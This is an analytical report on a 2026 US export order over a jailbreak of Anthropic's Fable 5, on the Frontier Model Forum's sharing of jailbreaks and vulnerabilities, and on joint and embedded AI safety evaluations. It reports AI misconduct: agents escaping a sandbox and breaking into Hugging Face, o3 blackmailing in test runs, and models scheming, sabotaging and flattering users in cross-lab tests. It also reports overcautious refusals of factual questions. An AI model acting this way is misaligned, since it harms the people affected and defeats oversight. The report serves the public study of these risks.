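To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. Many requests also come from other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, so a foreign employee might be using the model through an internal tool. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*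 (2026). Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without public notice or comment. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. He cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

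Anthropic was also probably not exporting anything to ordinary users, who send prompts and receive text but never receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

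Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether every conversation with a model is an export because users can copy its abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). By analogy with the treatment of object code, it wouldn't be. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

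Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority was plausible and suggested that some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. The published letter weakens that argument because Lutnick targeted the models and did not mention particular outputs. The government had a stronger case for restricting employees who handled the weights, but restricting them would not have taken Fable 5 away from the public.

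### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's case comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and unnamed officials. Anthropic published its own case that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find |
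| **Evidence** | The National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings | The government gave only verbal evidence, and its letter gave no details of the concern |
| **Chance to respond** | They spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate | The government gave it 90 minutes |
| **Response** | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions |

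The two sides disagree less about Amodei's response than this suggests. Politico's government sources said that he asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model, which is milder than a flat refusal. Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 in 90 minutes but probably could not have repaired it that quickly, since the eventual repair required a new filter. If Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, the company knew something about the issue, although it may not have known which finding officials meant.

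Anthropic has the better evidence on severity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

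Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. The comparisons show only that the output in Amazon's report was not especially dangerous. A method that gets harmless output past a filter might also get more dangerous output past it. Anthropic says this method did not expose any of the model's unique cyber abilities, because it only worked on requests within a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the filters block as a precaution.

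The best support for the government's decision would be its own technical analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

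#### Too many reasons

Officials also gave reasons that would require different remedies. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Scoop*, 2026), which Anthropic could not have done by improving a filter. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the basis for the suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

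There was also reason to question the government's motives. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company.

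### How access returned

Talks began in Washington on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the company's delegation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) said that Amodei kept out of the negotiations and that this reduced friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if officials were worried about unknown users and trusted the approved organisations.

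Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. His letter cited three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
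- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The department can reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change".

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A persistent user could still get through occasionally, but Anthropic says the resulting information would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research.

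#### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, but it might score higher on the third because the prompts were simple. A shared scale would have made it clearer where the two sides disagreed, but officials would still have had to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

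### What the case shows about ordered shutdowns

Anthropic withdrew a hosted model from customers worldwide less than five hours after receiving a legal order, though it had not done so after officials asked it to. This supports the argument that a government needs some legal power to overrule a lab, but in this case the government used that power on disputed evidence and without a published standard.

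On 18 June, four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick what that standard was. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. An official told Axios that the government was not targeting other models because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. That explains why the government singled out Anthropic, but not how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify an order. If any jailbreak were enough, no model at that level could go on general sale, since Anthropic and UK AISI had both shown that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect before Amazon called anyone.

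It also remained unclear how to appeal such an order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, so no court decided whether using a model is an export. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes that Lutnick's final letter contains no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal if the controls return. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the original letter and did not need to.

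#### The effect on customers and other labs

Customers had no warning. Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. British politicians said that hospitals and researchers had lost access too. Companies could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig advised them to check first whether their contracts, data rules or testing procedures allowed it. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension falls awkwardly between the brief outages that contracts usually cover with service credits and the long ones that might justify ending a contract.

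The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software. A shutdown meant to prevent cyberattacks can therefore weaken defences against them. Officials would need to weigh that effect against the danger of leaving the model running.

On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had described cooperation before release as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 episode could make labs less open with the government about their models. Amazon's part in it might also discourage a lab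 from telling another company about a weakness, if reporting it could lead to a shutdown.

#### Why Fable 5 was an easy model to withdraw

Officials feared what people might do with Fable 5, so cutting off its users was enough to address the danger. The model was not resisting shutdown, and it ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic also obeyed the order, although it disagreed.

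The order restricted who could have the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. American staff could presumably have kept using Mythos 5 inside the company. A similar order would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was running them in its own tests. It also would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy, because the thief could ignore the export licence requirement.

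## How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

Amazon and Anthropic already had a private channel for findings like the jailbreak that led to the June order. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in frontier models, attacks on them and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and its text is unpublished, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the FMF itself.

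### Who runs the forum and who belongs

The FMF is a non-profit under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, and it isn't independent of the labs. According to its *Our mission*, member firms fund its work through fees, and an operating board of their representatives oversees it. Chris Meserole is the executive director. The organisation has a policy against lobbying.

In their July 2023 launch announcement, Google and the other founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board that would bring in outside advice from people with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The Forum was still promising a global advisory board in 2024, but its more recent description of its governance doesn't mention one.

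*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee on 4 June, lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six as two years earlier. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member, and neither is DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. Their models are probably good enough to meet the FMF's membership definition of "frontier", which covers any model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore still qualify.

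One jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so a warning that reaches six firms doesn't protect the users of a seventh. In February 2026, the FMF said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this in May.

### What the members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with its member firms' experts and lawyers to define what the firms would share. During that time, it tried out briefings based on material its members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published threat reports, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms.

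The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. A lab might pass on a jailbreak, or evidence that somebody has planted harmful examples in training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab might describe a group that is trying to steal its weights and list the internet addresses the group uses.
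- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A lab might warn that a new model can give serious help with a chemical weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) deliberately kept the scope of its information sharing narrow. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that well-defined categories let the FMF bring together the teams building defences against a particular risk. A vague mandate would overwhelm those teams with reports they can't use, and might still miss the people who need a warning. This design is sensible for known dangers, but members may hesitate to share information about a new kind of problem that doesn't clearly belong in any category.

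### How a warning passes from one firm to another

The FMF has described the process only in outline. It seems to work roughly like this:

1. A member finds something that falls into one of the three categories.
2. It decides whether to share it.
3. It passes the information on confidentially, using legal and technical arrangements that the FMF set up to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.
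4. The other firms use it for permitted purposes only.

The FMF lists nine permitted purposes for using shared information, all limited to safety and security. They include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting attacks and preparing for incidents. For example, a lab that receives a jailbreak could generate similar prompts and train its own model to refuse them, but it couldn't use that material to improve its model's programming ability.

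That limit may be hard to enforce, because engineers can't unlearn what a rival has told them. The problem is probably smallest for jailbreaks, which have little use outside attack or defence. But a description of how a model acquired a dangerous skill could help a competitor build the same skill into its own model.

The FMF's published descriptions give no deadline for passing on an urgent warning. They also leave unclear whether a firm can share an item with only some members, and whether recipients have to report back on what they did with a warning.

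### What has passed through the channel

By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A lab can run a shared collection of jailbreaks against its own model, including attacks its red team never thought of.

The FMF has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. A dual-use prompt, such as a question about how a piece of malware works, could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These prompts are difficult for every lab to handle, because a model that refuses them all can't help defenders with legitimate questions.

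In May the FMF called its first-year results promising and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no figures and identified no specific fixes.

#### The exchange on model copying

The best-documented use of the channel is to detect companies that copy models. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three labs were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs without permission. The report relied on unnamed sources, but a longer version in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, said that OpenAI had confirmed its involvement. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

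OpenAI had told Congress in February that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models. A developer that wants many answers can spread its requests across multiple accounts and several labs, so each lab sees only part of the pattern. The labs could presumably recognise such an operation sooner by sharing what they observe.

Meserole told Congress that distillation is a safety problem because it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the developer releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. This argument is reasonable, but the labs also have a financial interest. One anonymous source in the Bloomberg report said US officials estimate that distillation costs the labs billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

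In this case, the labs protected their revenue by sharing information about someone else's misconduct. This shows that rivals will use the channel against a common opponent, but it is much weaker evidence that a lab would use it to report an embarrassing flaw in its own product.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the FMF objects to people using "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The table applies the FMF's distinctions to the Hugging Face incident. The examples illustrate the terms and are not a record of what OpenAI did in each case.

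| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Continuously, ideally before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as somebody identifies an incident |
| **Who is involved** | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | A company notifies an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
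| **Purpose** | To learn and prevent harm | To let officials oversee the industry | To contain the damage and recover |
| **Example** | Warning other labs that agents can reach the internet through a package service | Notifying a regulator of the break-in | Stopping the runs and revoking credentials |

The FMF shares information but has no role in stopping another company's model. Its slides for NIST's 2026 workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, held two days after the brief, state that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

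The brief recommends that sharing a problem with other firms should not inadvertently trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, since companies would otherwise share less. The FMF is probably right about that, but its members would also benefit if the rule let them tell competitors about a serious event without telling the government. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring companies to report serious events, such as break-ins, whether or not they have told anyone else.

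The FMF prefers voluntary sharing to mandatory reporting for near misses and other early signs of trouble. A regulator that required labs to report every anomaly would soon have more reports than it could read. However, voluntary sharing works only if staff recognise that an anomaly is important. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the 27 June alert and advised that the test could continue, so they would have had little reason to warn another lab about it.

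### What makes companies hold back

#### Antitrust law

Competitors who exchange information can coordinate their business decisions, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that regulators could treat an agreement between labs to slow development as an illegal restriction on output or innovation. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak carries much less legal risk because it doesn't commit any lab to sell less or release later.

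American regulators have already accepted similar exchanges about hacking. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle how companies may coordinate on capabilities or release dates.

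The FMF's categories for vulnerabilities and threats are close to what the regulators had in mind. Its category for capabilities is riskier, because a lab that warns its rivals about an unreleased model also tells them what it may soon sell.

Some people want Congress to remove the doubt about antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests copying the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It cites a draft from the Law Reform Institute that would protect companies when they exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy models.

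Antitrust officials are mostly sceptical of giving AI labs an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He suspects the large labs of wanting protection from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks real safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also thought his company's safety work with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver.

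The sceptics are probably right about jailbreaks, since the FMF's members already exchange them under existing law. Clearer rules would help more with warnings about unreleased capabilities. The debate continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities should be treated as ordinary safety cooperation or given special protection.

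#### Trade secrets, liability and export controls

A report on a weakness can reveal how a lab's safeguards work. It also creates evidence that the lab knew about the problem, which could matter in court if someone is later harmed. Recipients who do nothing about a warning take a similar risk. The FMF says that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

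A contract can reduce some of these fears by requiring members to keep information confidential and limit its use, but it can't stop a regulator or an injured customer from suing. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI models, therefore argues that the FMF's agreement lacks the legal protection companies need to share sensitive competitive information. It also warns that existing antitrust safe harbours may not cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning.

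In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. Eight days after he testified, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the technical details of a model count as controlled technology, a lab might need a licence to discuss them with a foreign engineer at another member firm.

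#### The danger of spreading an attack

Anyone who obtains a collection of working jailbreaks can use it to attack models. Once six companies hold copies, a thief or a careless employee at any of them could leak it. This is a good reason to keep the channel small, even though developers outside it don't get the warning.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that companies could anonymise incidents, combine them or control who sees the details. These methods protect the sender better than they help the recipient. If a lab removes the working prompt from a warning, nobody can use the prompt in an attack, but other labs can't test their models with it either.

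### How the cybersecurity industry does it

Banks and other businesses have long pooled warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry. A bank that detects an attack can send the attacker's internet address to other banks, which can block it almost at once.

AI companies usually have more work to do after a warning. A lab that hears about a jailbreak must first test whether it works on its own model. It may then have to train a new filter, as Anthropic did after Amazon's finding, and check how many harmless requests the filter blocks. A faster warning is still useful, but the lab won't be able to fix the problem within minutes.

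*AI Integrity* proposes an ISAC for frontier AI. Its members would include xAI as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the large cloud companies and national security agencies such as the NSA and FBI. The Department of Homeland Security would create a legal safe harbour for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* also favours a dedicated body, and suggests considering membership fees and different levels of access for different participants.

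Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, including the FMF's and the direct links between individual labs and the government, than start new institutions. He argues that this would be faster and more effective, and that the FMF complements the ISACs. He heads the FMF and so has an interest in favoring existing channels, but he has a point about speed, because rival labs need time to trust one another with their weaknesses.

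The stronger argument for a new centre is that it could include xAI and the government. But the government's presence could make companies less candid. After the June order, a lab might hesitate to describe its next jailbreak to a group that includes the NSA, unless the law restricted what the agencies could do with the information.

On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies, all FMF members, hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. They modelled the plan on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, though its enforcement powers are undecided. Its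 work would overlap more with the FMF's work on best practices than with the FMF's private exchange of warnings.

### Whether anyone outside can check

The FMF has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information, or whether any clause puts pressure on a firm that never contributes. They also don't know how many warnings the members have exchanged.

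The FMF says it keeps the exchanges private because members speak more openly if they know the information will stay confidential, and because some of the material would be dangerous to publish. It has promised to release more about its guidance and the lessons it has learned, and points to the improvements its members have made.

Those reasons justify keeping a jailbreak secret, but they don't explain why the main terms of the contract have to be secret too, or why the FMF couldn't publish how many warnings there were, how long they typically took to reach other firms and how many led to a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker. An outside auditor could also examine a sample of the warnings in confidence.

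The FMF's claim of concrete improvements is plausible, because a lab that receives a working jailbreak has a strong reason to fix its model. But the claim is too vague to show how many fixes labs have made. The FMF's operating board consists entirely of members' representatives, so the people best placed to demand a fuller account work for the companies that would have to provide it.

### The channel in June and July 2026

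Amazon's finding about Fable 5 belonged in the FMF's first category. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon promises to use bodies such as the FMF to share "threat patterns and indicators" and mitigations where appropriate. The public record does not appear to show whether Amazon used the FMF before its chief executive spoke to the White House. Exchanges there are confidential, so it may have done so without outsiders knowing.

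Anthropic would have gained little from a second warning, but the other four members could have tried the prompts on their own models before the order. Anthropic had to make that comparison afterwards. Sharing the finding through the FMF wouldn't necessarily have kept it from officials, because the agreement's published terms don't specify when a member should involve the government.

The record also appears not to show whether OpenAI warned other members through the FMF in July. Anthropic started searching its own evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. The timing suggests that the public news prompted the search, although a private warning in the same few days would also fit. If OpenAI had warned the other members when it opened its security incident on 5 July, Anthropic might have found its own breaches more than two weeks sooner. But at the time, OpenAI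 was treating the episode as a routine security fault.

It is unclear whether the agreement would have covered such a warning. An agent's ability to leave its sandbox might count as a capability of concern, under "model autonomy". A contractor's faulty network setting is harder to classify, since it is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. Yet problems with Irregular's tests affected four of the six members.

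The two outside companies that could have raised the alarm were not members either. Irregular ran the faulty tests, and Hugging Face detected the July break-in without knowing who was responsible. Because the exchange was restricted to six AI developers, neither company could use it to ask all the labs at once whether the agents were theirs.

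## Joint tests, outside evaluators and incident reports

A company outside the Frontier Model Forum can still learn what went wrong at a lab if somebody publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of each other's models, and in late 2026 both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Labs also publicly describe some of their incidents. Several governments require incident reports, but their rules did not clearly cover the Hugging Face breach.

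### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

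Both teams used the public, paid developer interface, and each company relaxed some outer filters that would have blocked the tests. The testers still saw less than a lab's own red team would. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic could not use tests that relied on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

#### What each lab found

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. When asked factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 refused far less often. In a test about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more answers.

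OpenAI tested the models for scheming with 13 simulated tasks, running each 100 times. In one, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that using it would produce a much better result. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and OpenAI saw almost no difference between the two companies overall. OpenAI had designed most of the tasks to catch its own smaller models, so the comparison slightly understates how well its models did.

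Anthropic had a version of Claude hold about 1,000 long conversations with each model, plus 250 longer ones. o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a separate simulation, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had altered the scenario for those two models, so their rates can't be compared with the other models' rates.

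Anthropic's praise for o3 is credible because the company had no commercial reason to publish it. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found.

#### Why the labs may not do it often

A tester who doesn't know a model well can easily underestimate it. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that gap to their own setup, which discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between turns.

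In one of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini on resistance to jailbreaks. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the difference came from errors by the automatic grader.

The exercise also covered only models already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so neither lab could have used the other's findings to stop a release.

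The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such projects to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They preferred to publish tests, as Anthropic has done with several, so that any developer can run them. However, publishing tests increases the risk that models will have been trained on them.

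### Evaluators from outside the labs

#### Government institutes

A government institute can test several companies' models and notice when two of them share a fault. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they had access for a limited period, ran separate but complementary tests, and gave OpenAI their findings before the launch. The American institute, now called CAISI, later tested Fable 5's safeguards, and the British institute, UK AISI, has since tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

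In this arrangement, the tested lab receives the findings first and in the most detail. Its competitors learn what the institute publishes, which may leave out anything that would help an attacker.

METR, a non-profit, has tried assessing several labs at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from misalignment in the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR said the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An assessor with access to all four labs can compare them directly, which none of them can do alone.

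#### Who is now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

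These terms probably came from hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face and is working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture.

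OpenAI signed up four organisations in November. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** (six staff) | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
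| **SecureBio**, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| **Apollo Research** (six staff, four months) | OpenAI | Whether models undermine their own alignment or control | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| **METR** | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest RL run | Public reporting planned |
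| **Transluce** (six weeks) | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| **Goodfire** | OpenAI | Models during training runs | Will publish, though mainly writing for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo have the right to explain the conditions of its work. Readers who know what Apollo could not see are less likely to mistake a narrow check for a general finding of safety. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

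Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, because its evaluators do not have employee-level access. He is right about the access, since METR can look around at Anthropic much as an employee would, while OpenAI's assessors each get only what a defined project requires. They could miss a fault outside all of those projects, such as the shared credential that OpenAI's research jobs used in July. OpenAI does benefit from having four groups with different methods.

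#### What the White House accord adds

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, after the September pledges and before the first appointments. The companies agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

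The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its main contribution is to bring in companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI and Nvidia. Forum members Amazon and Microsoft were not among the six signatories.

A company could probably keep its promise with something much weaker than an embedded evaluator, such as an auditor who reviews documents without working inside the lab. OpenAI presented its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and he fears the company is backing away from it.

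#### Whether embedded evaluators are independent

Labs choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, rejects the whole idea and, according to The Indian Express (2026), compared it to expecting cult members to report objectively on their own cult. He would rather have regulators require labs to disclose their architecture, training data and testing.

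METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticize a lab publicly and still work with it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

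METR also does not accept payment for this work, but labs give it access and free use of their models, so it depends on them more for access than for income.

One critical review can't show that every evaluator would be as frank. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so McGraw's objection applies to it much more strongly. Anthropic compares METR's role to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for the regulator and the bank can't send them away. METR has no such authority, so although it can tell the public about a danger, it can't order Anthropic to address it.

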